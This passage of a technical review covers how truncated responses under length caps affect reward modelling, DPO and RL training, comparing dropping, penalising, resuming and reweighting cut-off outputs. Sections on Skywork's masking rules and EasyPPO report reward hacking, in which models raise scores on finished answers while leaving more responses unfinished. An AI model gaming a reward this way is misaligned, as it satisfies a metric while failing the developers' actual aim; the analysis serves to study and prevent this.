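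Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, pointed out a weakness in this method. Suppose the best answer to a question and two poor answers share an opening, while a middling answer starts differently. The middling answer loses to the best one but beats both poor ones. The shared opening therefore wins only one comparison out of three, so it scores lower than the middling answer's opening even though it can lead to the best answer.

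Their new method scores an opening by its best possible ending. It trains on complete pairs as usual, and also trains the score of each opening to equal the highest score available after adding one more token:

V(opening) = max over next tokens of V(opening + next token).

Applying this rule repeatedly carries the score of the best complete response back to its first token. On Reddit summaries, the new method's average score was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the 2024 method. It also took five minutes instead of 31, because its reward model scores all possible next tokens at once. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 1.80 and 1.63, a difference well within the margin of error.

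The best possible ending is a useful standard for steering a model, but the wrong one for judging a response that a cap has already cut off, because no one can choose how that response ends. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which one opening leads equally often to a response worth 6 and a response worth −6, while another always leads to a response worth 4. A system that can choose the next token should prefer the first opening and steer towards the 6.

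If those values are Bradley–Terry scores, the response with the uncertain ending has an 88% chance of winning after the good ending and almost none after the bad one, or 44% overall. Scoring openings by their best endings gives 6 against 4, which implies an 88% chance. Averaging the scores of the endings gives 0 against 4, which implies about 2%. The 2024 method estimates the 44% directly, provided that the endings in its training data are typical of what the model writes. The property that Rashid and colleagues criticise is therefore an advantage for censored responses. However, the method needs verdicts on complete responses, which capped data lack.

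Xie and colleagues also label openings with the verdicts on the full responses, but their method, SP-PRM, keeps a pair of openings only if a second reward model, the reference, also scores the opening of the winning response higher. They added this consistency filter because the verdicts on full responses often differed from GPT-4's and DeepSeek-V3's choices between the openings, and they feared that training on all of those verdicts would make the reward model worse at capturing meaning. SP-PRM weights each remaining pair by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. A pair that the reference scores two points apart gets about 1.9 times the weight of a near tie.

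In one HH-RLHF experiment, a reward model guided a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by choosing between short chunks of text. GPT-4 judged the guided responses at least as good as unguided ones in 68.0% of cases with an ordinary reward model, 74.3% with SP-PRM, and 64.7% when SP-PRM's filter and weights were removed. In one example, guiding the model token by token without the filter and weights produced a repetitive and incoherent response.

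Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that partial scores can be misleading. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 54.0% of the problems without guidance. Guiding each token with an ordinary reward model lowered this to 45.5%, and SP-PRM brought it back to only 52.5%. When the ordinary reward model chose among 16 complete answers, accuracy rose to 63.5%, and SP-PRM raised it to 65.5%.

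SP-PRM also improved agreement between scores for openings and final verdicts only modestly, to about 65% after 50 tokens. The filter removes pairs in which a response starts badly and recovers, or starts well and goes wrong, and these are the pairs where a length cap does the most harm. A model trained without them is likely to give openings too much weight.

### Which tasks are safer to cut

No experiment seems to have compared tasks under a fixed length cap, so the following judgments are inferences from the results above.

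Refusals are probably the safest responses to judge by their opening. When Xiao and colleagues cut the longer response in a safety dataset, the share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 45.2% to 82.1% for a Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for a Llama model. They attribute this to refusals being recognisable from the first words. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, cutting Skywork data to 25% lowered accuracy on safety only from 0.8216 to 0.8030, while accuracy on chat fell to 0.5978. Safety accuracy fell by six or seven points with UltraFeedback and RLHFlow data, so a quarter of the response may be too little even for safety. A short fragment could also omit harmful instructions that follow a refusal.

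The opening should also predict verdicts on tone fairly well, because a rude or overly formal response is usually that way throughout. The same should be true for short factual questions where the answer comes first, as in the memory experiments described earlier.

Proofs and long calculations are much riskier to judge by their openings, because of late mistakes like the one in the irrationality proof described earlier. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. For one of its reward models, which score mathematical solutions one step at a time, the score halfway through a step explained 63% of the variation in the score for the full step. But this result covers only the rest of the same step, and a proof can fail in a later one.

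Judging code from its opening is also risky if the program is incomplete, as in the earlier spending example, where the cap removed the function that printed the totals. It is safer if the program is already complete, which a developer can often check by running the code. Prose has no such test, and an email to a customer may read well for three paragraphs before promising a refund that the company doesn't offer.

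## Dropping, penalising or keeping cut-off responses in reinforcement learning

The best evidence on how to handle cut-off responses comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. There, the developer sets the length cap and knows which responses hit it, and a program scores each response by checking its final answer or running its code. Several groups have trained the same model under different rules for cut-off responses and compared the results, but nobody seems to have done this with preference pairs.

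Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe this kind of training as a loop. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, the scores determine an update to the model, and the updated model writes the next batch. If the update has to wait for every response, a few very long ones delay the whole batch. In the measurements they collected, generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for each step, so developers have a strong reason to keep the cap on response length low.

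DPO trains on a fixed set of existing pairs, while reinforcement learning scores new responses from the model as it changes (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*). The rule for cut-off responses in reinforcement learning can therefore affect how many responses the model leaves unfinished in the next batch. Preference training often uses a fixed set of pairs, where that number can't change, but dropping or penalising cut-off responses distorts averages in the same way as in reinforcement learning.

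### The update and the critic

Each response has an *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline that estimates the model's typical reward on that prompt. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Two common methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from the text so far. The policy in PPO is called the *actor*. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

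A developer therefore has to decide whether a cut-off response should change the policy directly, and whether it should count towards the baseline. The second decision matters a great deal.

### A fixed penalty and a gradual one

The oldest approach is to give every cut-off response the same bad score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) call this the "EOS trick" in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, and gave any summary with no end token a reward of −1, whatever its content. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the 2019 work on story continuations, used a similar procedure.

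Some rule like this was necessary because the reward model produces a number at every token, but training adjusts only the one at the end token, so a summary without an end token has no meaningful score. The numbers at other positions were almost always negative. In one example, the model gave −4.63 at the word "leave" and 0.65 at the end token of the same summary. A developer who used the last number as the score for a cut-off summary would usually penalise it by accident.

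The fixed score of −1 also encourages short summaries, but it isn't always a penalty. Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. In one of their examples, the human summary scored −1.66, and a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.42. That model would have scored higher, at −1, if its summary had run past the length limit.

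They also describe how developers can cause cut-off responses by mistake. Texts in a batch must be padded to the same length, and many developers use the end token as padding. Training software then ignores the real end tokens along with the padding, so the model often fails to learn when to stop.

A gradual penalty starts before the cap. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds this term to the reward of a response with length |y|:

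- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- −1, if |y| > L_max

L_max is the cap and L_cache is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. In the experiments, the cap was 20,480 tokens and the zone covered the last 4,096, so the penalty began at 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, so its total is 0.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the cap gets 0, and a response that reaches the cap with no answer gets −2.

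This lowers the reward for responses that only just finish, so the model gets some training signal before its responses are cut off. It also deliberately undervalues long correct answers. That makes sense if the product will have a similar limit, as with the composite strategy for estimands, but it is harder to justify if the cap exists only to save training time.

### Dropping cut-off responses

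*DAPO* also tests *overlong filtering*, which leaves cut-off responses out of the policy update. The concern was that a penalty would give the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid, since a sound argument can be penalised just for being too long.

The DAPO paper adds its changes one at a time and tests the model on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%. Excluding cut-off responses from the loss raised this to 36%, and a change to the update rule that encourages varied responses raised it to 38%. A penalty that increases gradually as responses approach the length limit brought it to 41%, and two further changes brought it to 50%. Both the exclusion and the gradual penalty seem to have helped, but the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes.

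He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, reached a less favourable conclusion about filtering. They trained models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, beginning with a cap of about 8,000 tokens (8K). Around 40% of responses hit it at the start. A cut-off response earned 0 because it had no final answer, so the average reward on a prompt was

average reward = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of finished responses).

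Training can raise overall accuracy by increasing either the share of responses that finish or the accuracy of those that do. Over the first 100 steps, the share that finished rose quickly, and overall accuracy went up even though the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply.

The fall in accuracy could have happened even if the model improved. Suppose 60 of 100 responses finish and 42 of them are correct, which is 70%. If the model learns to finish 20 more, mostly on harder problems, and gets eight of those right, the accuracy of finished responses drops to 62.5%, even though the number of correct answers rises from 42 to 50. He and colleagues don't test this explanation, but any measure that covers only finished responses can have this problem.

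They compared three rules for handling cut-off responses, aiming to make training focus on accuracy instead of length. *No mask* treats cut-off responses as wrong. *Mask before* removes them before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. *Mask after* includes them in that calculation but then sets their advantages to zero. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight responses, of which three are correct, one is incorrect and four were cut off.

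| Rule | Correct | Incorrect | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask before | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| Mask after | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

When cut-off responses are masked before the group's mean reward is computed, the model is penalised for wrong answers but not for reaching the length cap. If all the finished responses are correct, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the masking happens after the mean is computed, those correct responses still have positive advantages, because the cut-off responses lower the mean.

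The experimental results were consistent with the table. With mask before, finished responses became more accurate, but the share of cut-off responses also rose and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues consider this a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Mask after gave results between the other two.

He and colleagues tested the models with a 32K limit, which few responses reach, and found that training with either mask gave the same accuracy as training without one. But training without a mask cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and the model could still learn to write longer responses when the cap rose later. They therefore trained their final models without a mask.

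### Filtering at different caps

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Nvidia, raising the cap on response length in four stages. At each stage, they compared filtering out cut-off responses with giving them a negative reward, starting both runs from the same model.

| Cap | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| 8K | Clear benefit |
| 16K | Smaller benefit |
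| 24K | Almost none |
| 32K | Harmful |

About 30% of responses exceeded the 8K cap at the start of training, and Liu and colleagues think penalising so many added a lot of noise. Higher caps left less noise to remove. At 32K, the penalty also taught the model to reason more concisely, so more of its answers fitted within the cap.

Filtering did modest harm at 32K. The model trained without it scored 71.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 70.2% for the model trained with it. That difference alone would be weak evidence, because repeating such a test 64 times still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. But the model trained without filtering also scored higher on AIME 2025 and on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where the larger gap was 48.0% to 45.1%.

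Nvidia's unfiltered model stayed ahead of the filtered one on all four tests even with a longer limit of 64K, though by only 0.3 points on AIME 2025. The developers of DeepCoder, an open coding model, had suggested that filtering helps models use longer limits, so the filtered model might have been expected to catch up.

These results are consistent with *DAPO*'s finding that filtering can help at a moderate cap, but they conflict with Skywork's results at 8K. Nvidia and Skywork used different starting models and problems. Nvidia used relatively easy questions at this stage, most of which a much larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

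In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Alibaba, offer an explanation for the effect of the cap. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models and found, as Nvidia did, that filtering out cut-off responses helped a lot with an 8K cap and little with a 20K cap. The responses removed at 20K were often repetitive or showed no sign of ending, whereas more of those removed at 8K contained sensible reasoning and had just reached the cap before finishing.

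Suppose finished responses earn an average reward of m, and cut-off responses would have averaged q with no length limit. Scoring a cut-off response as 0 undervalues it by q on average. Dropping it affects the overall average as if it had scored m, which overvalues it by m − q. Scoring it as 0 therefore gives the smaller error when q is less than half of m.

Suppose m is 0.6. If most responses cut off at 8K are sound and q is 0.5, scoring them as 0 gives an error of 0.5, while dropping them gives an error of 0.1. If most responses cut off at 32K are stuck in loops and q is 0.05, scoring them as 0 gives an error of 0.05, while dropping them gives an error of 0.55. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern in the Nvidia and Alibaba experiments. The example assumes that the product will have no length cap.

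The Alibaba group also found that filtering reduced how often models repeated themselves without stopping. In models that had already learned to follow instructions, the share of cut-off responses with this problem grew during training without filtering but stayed low with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that filtering helps a model distinguish finished responses from truncated ones.

That is possible, but the figure is a share of cut-off responses, not of all responses, so it would also fall if the model wrote more non-repetitive responses that hit the cap. At 20K, models trained with filtering did tend to write longer responses.

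### Dropping only some of them

If some cut-off responses are sound and others are loops, it seems better to treat them differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, do this for coding models. Their method sets a response's advantage to zero only if it meets four conditions:

- it reached the cap
- it is correct or incomplete, rather than incorrect
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them
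- a random draw selects it, with a probability the developer chooses

All other cut-off responses keep their usual advantages, so a loop still counts as a failure.

The test for loops is crude because it detects a repeating passage only if the passage's length divides evenly into 128. It would detect the loop if a model kept repeating one token, but not if it kept repeating a 100-token paragraph, because the two windows would start at different points in the paragraph.

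The random draw limits masking because masking too much made training unstable. Performance rose quickly and then fell with complete masking, but rose more slowly to a higher peak with less. Masking 30% of the eligible responses made outputs grow longer about as fast as masking all cut-off responses did.

On LiveCodeBench, the full method scored 37.7% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.9% for the researchers' implementation of DAPO. When the same models were allowed responses up to twice the training cap, they scored 38.7% and 36.3%, respectively. The method also chooses the sampling temperature in a new way, so the conditional mask may not account for all of these gains.

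### What a model learns when the critic ignores cut-off responses

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why filtering out cut-off responses can make a model finish less often. They compared three rules for handling cut-off responses by training Qwen3.5-9B with PPO on 200 open-ended coding problems, with a cap of 32,768 tokens.

When cut-off responses were filtered from both the actor's and the critic's updates, the average reward of finished responses improved, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and the average reward over all responses stayed low. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor's updates gave the best results of the three, though cut-off responses still rose suddenly and the reward dropped near step 160.

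The derivation considers a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and R(y) the reward. Write P for the probability of finishing, which is the sum of π(y) over all responses that fit under the cap. Write N for the sum of π(y)·R(y) over the same responses. The average reward of a finished response is then

M = N / P.

A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict M, whereas an ordinary critic would learn the average over all responses.

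The next step is to ask how M changes when the model's parameters change. The quotient rule gives

∇M = (∇N − M·∇P) / P,

where ∇ means the direction and rate of change with respect to the parameters. Both N and P are sums over finished responses, and ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y). Substituting this in gives

∇M = Σ (π(y) / P) · (R(y) − M) · ∇log π(y), summed over finished responses.

The fraction π(y)/P is the probability of response y among finished responses, and R(y) − M is its advantage when the critic predicts M. The right-hand side is therefore the average update the actor receives when cut-off responses are left out of both the actor's and the critic's updates, so training pushes M upwards. The probability of finishing, P, affects M only as a divisor, and the objective does not reward the model for raising P.

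Consider two policies answering the same prompt, with a reward of 0 for every cut-off response.

| Policy | Share finished | Average reward when finished | Average over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Policy A earns twice as much reward overall, but the filtered objective ranks B higher because it compares only 0.6 with 0.9. A model could become more like B by answering only when its working has gone well, and otherwise continuing until it reaches the cap.

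Dropping cut-off responses is complete-case analysis, and it has the same flaw as dropping the patients who leave a trial. The flaw is worse in reinforcement learning because the model can change which of its responses count, and training rewards it for doing so, whereas a trial's analyst doesn't influence which patients leave.

Whether policy A is better than policy B depends on the value of a cut-off response. Suppose the cap is temporary, and both policies' cut-off responses would have earned an average of v if they had finished. A would then average 0.54 + 0.1v and B 0.27 + 0.7v, so B is better if v is above 0.45. Even then, M would be the wrong measure, because it is 0.9 for B whatever the value of v.

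### Keeping them in the baseline

Zhou and colleagues recommend filtering only the actor's updates. Cut-off responses then don't change the policy directly, but the critic still learns from their low rewards and predicts V, the average over all responses. The actor's average update becomes

∇M + (M − V) · ∇log P.

The new second term makes finishing more likely whenever finished responses earn more than the overall average. If cut-off responses earn 0, then V equals P·M and the term's weight, M − V, is (1 − P)·M. This weight is 0.63 for policy B and only 0.06 for policy A, so the term pushes policy B towards finishing much more strongly.

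Filtering only the actor's updates still pushes the policy towards finishing too weakly for a developer who wants the highest overall reward. The gradient of P·M is P times [∇M + M·∇log P], so the push towards finishing should have weight M relative to the push to improve finished answers. The filtering gives it only 1 − P of that weight, which is 70% for policy B and 10% for policy A. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of filtering is biased, and prove that the bias disappears as cut-off responses become rare.

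The derivation treats a whole response as one action. PPO in practice assigns an advantage to each token, so the exact result may not hold, though the critic's predictions shift in a similar way. The experiments are stronger evidence because they used PPO itself. In a second comparison, on mathematics problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens, joint filtering again led to more cut-off responses and lower scores. So excluding cut-off responses from the critic's training isn't necessarily safe at a low cap, even though filtering helped at low caps in the Nvidia and Alibaba experiments.

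Skywork's results fit this explanation even though GRPO has no critic. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, so "mask before" corresponds to filtering both the actor's and the critic's updates, and "mask after" corresponds to filtering only the actor's. In both studies, the share of cut-off responses grew when the baseline excluded them. *DAPO* describes its filter as masking the loss of cut-off responses, which would leave them in the group's mean. This may partly explain why its filter worked well.

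Filtering only the actor's updates did about as well as no filtering at first on the mathematics problems, but training later collapsed. Its best score on AIME 2024 was 60.7%, below the 64.1% of PPO with no filtering. On the coding problems, two of three runs collapsed.

Zhou and colleagues blame the remaining instability on the critic, which learns from rewards that vary much more on some prompts than others. Their full method, EasyPPO, gives noisy prompts less weight in the critic's training and splits each batch into smaller parts, so that one extreme response affects fewer others. None of its three coding runs collapsed. It reached 65.5% on AIME 2024, although most comparisons between methods use a single run of each.

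### From sampled responses to preference pairs

The reversal between policies A and B can also happen in preference data. Suppose the two policies answer the same prompts, each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the outcomes are independent. Raters prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one and declare a tie otherwise.

If the developer drops every pair with a cut-off response, B wins 86% of the remaining pairs that have a winner. If the developer keeps cut-off responses and counts them as incorrect, A wins 76%. A developer who chose a model by the first figure would pick B, which leaves 70% of its answers unfinished.

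With a fixed dataset, this selection happens only once. But some developers collect preferences in rounds, using responses from the latest model each time. If they drop the pairs with cut-off responses in every round, the model never trains on a pair in which an unfinished response loses. The model could then drift towards longer responses, with nothing in the remaining data to correct it. No experiment seems to have tested this, but developers could watch for it by recording the share of pairs dropped in each round.

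DPO has no direct equivalent to keeping cut-off responses in the baseline. It has no separate baseline, so a dropped pair has no influence on training.

The scores also differ. A checker that needs a final answer gives every cut-off response a 0, so researchers who keep these responses know exactly what scores they are keeping. Raters' verdicts on cut-off responses probably mix different kinds of judgment, as described earlier, and a penalty would require the developer to overrule some of those verdicts.

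Dropping pairs that contain a cut-off response also means that a reward model trained on the remaining pairs is trained only on finished responses, but it will have to score unfinished ones too in reinforcement learning. The developer then needs a separate rule for those, such as the fixed score of −1 that Huang and colleagues used.

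## Ways to correct a preference dataset that contains cut-off responses

A developer who still has the model and its sampling settings can resume a cut-off response from where it stopped, and so doesn't need to make assumptions about the missing text. This may not be possible in a clinical trial, because a patient who leaves may never come back.

Medical researchers sometimes trace lost patients, and even a small sample can change their estimates a great deal. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 people taking HIV drugs in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had stopped visiting their clinics. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of these lost patients and learned whether 2,163 were alive. When the researchers weighted the traced patients to represent all the lost ones, estimated two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0%. They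 didn't learn what happened to the other quarter of the sample, whose death rate may have been different. A developer with access to the model, by contrast, can resume every cut-off response in a sample.

Researchers have tested most of the methods below in reinforcement learning, in distillation (training one model on another's feedback) or in predicting how long programs run. Using them to correct preference verdicts is a proposal. *Shallow Preference Signals* does experiment on preference pairs, but it measures the effect of shortening responses and doesn't test whether a correction works.

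### Finding the cut-off responses

If nobody saved the stop reasons, the developer can look for a missing end token or a token count equal to the cap. If only the text survives, the developer has to rely on punctuation. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* strips trailing spaces and formatting marks, then counts an answer as complete if its last character is an emoji or closes a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row. This test misses any response that was cut off just after a full stop.

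Some responses that hit a cap contain no text. In the same study, GPT-5.2 returned 136 empty responses, with no error message, under a 1,024-token cap. They came from 43 of the 250 prompts, and when the model did answer those prompts, its answers were unusually long. An earlier version of the analysis counted the empty responses as answers that named no brand.

An empty response leaves nothing to resume, so it is better to generate all the responses to that prompt again under a higher cap, including the ones that finished. Replacing only the failures biases the dataset toward short responses. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a prompt are too long for the original cap. If the developer generates one replacement for each of these under a higher cap, 70% of the replacements will be short, and long responses will make up only 9% of the final set.

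### Resuming a random sample

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random sample of the pairs with a cut-off response, without looking at the verdicts.
2. Give the original model the prompt and the fragment, and let it continue under a higher cap.
3. Ask raters to judge the completed pairs, without telling them which response the cap had stopped.
4. Use the new verdicts to estimate the verdicts for the pairs outside the sample.

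If cut-off responses are concentrated in one part of the data, the developer should sample each part separately. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, 69% of the responses without closing punctuation came from the half of the experiment that asked for answers in Norwegian. A simple random sample of these responses would probably contain fewer English responses than Norwegian ones.

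The second step fails if the prompt stated the length limit, because the model may have shaped the response to fit it. Asking a chat model to "please continue" doesn't work either, because that request changes the prompt.

Resuming is already common in reinforcement learning, where it saves time. *APRIL* (2025) starts more responses than it needs, stops the unfinished ones once enough have finished, and resumes them in the next training step. Gholipour and colleagues point out that a resumed response contains text from older versions of the model. A developer correcting a dataset can avoid this by resuming each response with the version that wrote the fragment. If that version is no longer available, another model's ending may be a poor substitute.

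The cap may stop a reasoning model before it begins its answer. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected responses that had reached 30,000 tokens. They let the model finish any response that had stopped partway through the final answer. If a response had stopped during the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and had the model answer immediately.

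They used the results to teach a 14-billion-parameter model when to stop reasoning. The share of LiveCodeBench responses in which the model was still reasoning at 40,960 tokens fell from 60% to 0.1%, and its score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. Forcing an answer makes sense if the product will also force one, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without a cap, because more reasoning might have led to a different answer.

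Some responses will hit the higher cap too, so the developer needs a rule for these before the raters start.

### What the new verdicts can show

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both finish on 700 of them, and A wins 385 of those pairs, or 55%. On the other 300, the length cap cuts off A's response, and A wins 105, or 35%. A therefore wins 490 of the 1,000 pairs, or 49%.

The developer resumes 100 of the 300 cut-off responses, and A wins 44 of the completed pairs. Each completed pair represents three of the cut-off pairs, so A would have won about 132 of the 300 and 517 of the 1,000. A is now ahead with 51.7%, although sampling only 100 pairs leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way.

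Some verdicts will change even if the ending makes no difference. In the memory study described earlier, people who judged a comparison twice switched sides 32% of the time. At that rate, about 96 of the 300 verdicts would change if new raters judged the same fragments. If the two judgments are independent, about 48 would move in each direction and A's total would stay roughly the same. But if the developer re-judged only the 195 pairs that A had lost, A would gain about 48 wins from noise alone.

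To find out how often the ending matters, the developer can ask a second group of raters to judge the same fragments. If 32% of verdicts change when the second group sees the fragments and 45% change when raters see the completed responses, the endings account for roughly the extra 13 percentage points. Even if many verdicts change, the ranking of the models may stay the same, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

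The closest test on preference pairs is the check described earlier, in which Xiao and colleagues gave shortened responses new endings. They did this to check the labels on shortened responses, not to correct judgments of incomplete responses.

A developer who is collecting new data could generate every response in full, shorten copies afterwards, and have one group of raters read the shortened copies and another read the full responses. *ESPO* (2026), which describes a way to stop unpromising responses early during reinforcement learning, uses a similar approach to measure the method's errors. The researchers let the responses finish but hid everything after the stopping point from the training update, so they could count the correct answers that stopping would have lost.

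### Drawing the cap at random

Randomly varying the cap across responses solves the positivity problem up to the largest cap, much as in the earlier example of busy servers. But here the developer chooses the probabilities and so doesn't have to estimate them, and the cap can't be related to the kind of prompt.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 pairs gets a cap of 512 or 2,048 tokens with equal probability. In 600 pairs, both responses need at most 512 tokens, and the wordier model would win half. In the other 400, the longer response needs between 513 and 2,048 tokens, and the wordier model would win 70%, so its true win rate over all pairs is 58%. With random caps, the developer sees both full responses in all 600 short pairs but only about 200 of the long ones, so the wordier model wins about 440 of 800, or 55%. Counting each of those 200 long pairs twice gives 580 of 1,000, the true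 rate.

Both responses in a pair should share one cap. If the caps were drawn separately, a pair in which both responses needed more than 512 tokens would be complete only a quarter of the time. Its weight would be four instead of two, making the estimate noisier.

Giving a random half of the pairs the higher cap from the start produces data statistically equivalent to resuming a random half of the cut-off pairs later. Resuming lets the developer decide after seeing how many responses hit the cap, but it requires the model to remain available.

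Two recent training methods use this kind of weighting. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a small "student" model on its own text, with a larger "teacher" model giving feedback on every token. They stop each response at a random point and weight each token before that point by one over its probability of being generated.

In their mathematics experiments, the maximum length was 16,384 tokens and the stopping points were 128 tokens apart. Tokens in the first block always appear and have a weight of 1, those just past the middle have a weight of 2, and those in the last block have a weight of 128. The student generated 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 29.4%, compared with 30.1% when it finished every response. The training loss fluctuated about four times as much from step to step.

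Zhang and colleagues' proof requires that removing later text does not change the loss for an earlier token. This holds when a teacher gives feedback on each token separately, but not when a rater judges a whole response, because the verdict can depend on the last line. For preference pairs, the weights must therefore apply to complete pairs, and verdicts on fragments must be left out.

*PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) uses similar weights in reinforcement learning. The method generates and scores every response in full, then uses only an opening of random length in the update, so no verdict is missing. In one comparison, a Qwen model scored 83.6% on a mathematics test with random cutoffs averaging 512 tokens and 83.3% with a fixed cutoff at 512. When the method chose the cutoff probabilities separately for each prompt, keeping more text where the outcome was still uncertain, the model scored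 85.0% with an average of only 128 tokens. A developer might likewise resume more of the cut-off responses to prompts where the ending is likely to matter, such as requests for code, and adjust the weights to match.

### Estimating the value of the missing text

The developer can also generate several endings for each fragment. Hwang and Kim did this for mathematics problems, generating 32 continuations from each of several points in a response and counting how many reached the right answer. The success rate often settled well before the response ended. For a preference pair, raters would compare each completed version with the other response, and the developer would average the verdicts. Averaging the quality scores before making the comparison can give the wrong probability, as in the earlier example of an ending that adds or subtracts two points. Few developers could pay people to judge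 32 versions of every pair, so they would probably use a reward model, and any biases it has could affect the verdicts.

A cheaper option is to predict the remainder value directly. Researchers who train simulated robots often do this when an exercise runs out of time. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the time limit is not part of the task, the target for learning should be

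reward so far + predicted value of the position where time ran out.

Using a prediction to complete a total like this is called *bootstrapping*. Pardo and colleagues illustrate it with an agent moving on a small grid. The agent earns 20 points for reaching one corner and 50 for reaching the opposite one, and it loses a point for each move. Training stops after three steps. An agent that treats the time limit as the end of the task learns to go to the nearer corner. With bootstrapping, it learns to go to the corner worth 50 points, even if that takes more than three steps. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for a million steps.

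If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues instead recommend telling the agent how much time is left. Whether the limit is part of the task corresponds to whether a product has a cap. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports "termination" and "truncation" separately. The remaining value is zero after termination, but the algorithm has to estimate it after truncation. A preference dataset that doesn't record stop reasons loses this distinction.

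Bootstrapping needs reliable predictions of what follows the cut-off, and capped text provides little basis for them. A robot may reach the same position at step 10 in one episode and at step 300 in another, so it can learn what tends to happen next. A response can reach token 512 only at step 512, so under a fixed cap of 512 tokens no example shows what follows. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting positions, but a response always starts at its first token.

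*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this problem by resuming unfinished responses. It updates the policy about every 8,000 tokens and continues any unfinished response in the next step, up to about 24,000 tokens. At each pause, it assumes that one more token would leave the expected reward unchanged. The critic learns only from finished responses. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62% on AIME 2024, and training took 60% less time than with ordinary PPO. The assumption is reasonable for a single token, but a preference judgment depends on all of the missing text.

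### Lessons from unfinished running times

Researchers who predict how long programs take also have to estimate times for runs that were stopped at a timeout. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) explains Schmee and Hahn's 1979 method for doing this. The method fits a model to the finished runs, predicts a bell curve of possible times for each unfinished run, and discards the part of the curve below the timeout. It then fills in the mean of what is left, refits the model, and repeats. If the timeout is 60 seconds and the model predicts 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, the filled-in time is about 73 seconds.

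Tornede and colleagues compared ways of handling unfinished runs in 26 collections of problems, where the goal was to choose the fastest program for each problem. In some collections, more than 70% of the runs had timed out. Dropping those runs worked worst. For three of the four selection methods affected by how unfinished runs were handled, using the timeout as the run's time worked best. The Schmee–Hahn method brought no improvement in the one selection method where they tried it. Survival analysis models, which need no filled-in times, did better on average than any of these.

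The same methods should work for estimating the lengths of cut-off responses. They are much less useful for estimating quality, because a bad ending could make the full response worse than its visible part. The developer therefore can't discard the part of the curve below the visible part's quality. Without that step, the Schmee–Hahn method just predicts the quality of cut-off responses from finished ones, which assumes that both follow the same pattern.

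### Recording ties

If the model is no longer available, the developer could record every pair with a cut-off response as a tie. This is cheap, but it is different from dropping the pair. When a tie counts as half a win for each side, its loss is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is smallest when d is zero, so training pulls the scores together. In the example with 1,000 pairs, A's win rate is 49% with the original verdicts, 55% if the developer drops the 300 pairs, and 53.5% if they count as ties. A tie is sensible only if the developer believes that each response would have won about half the time.

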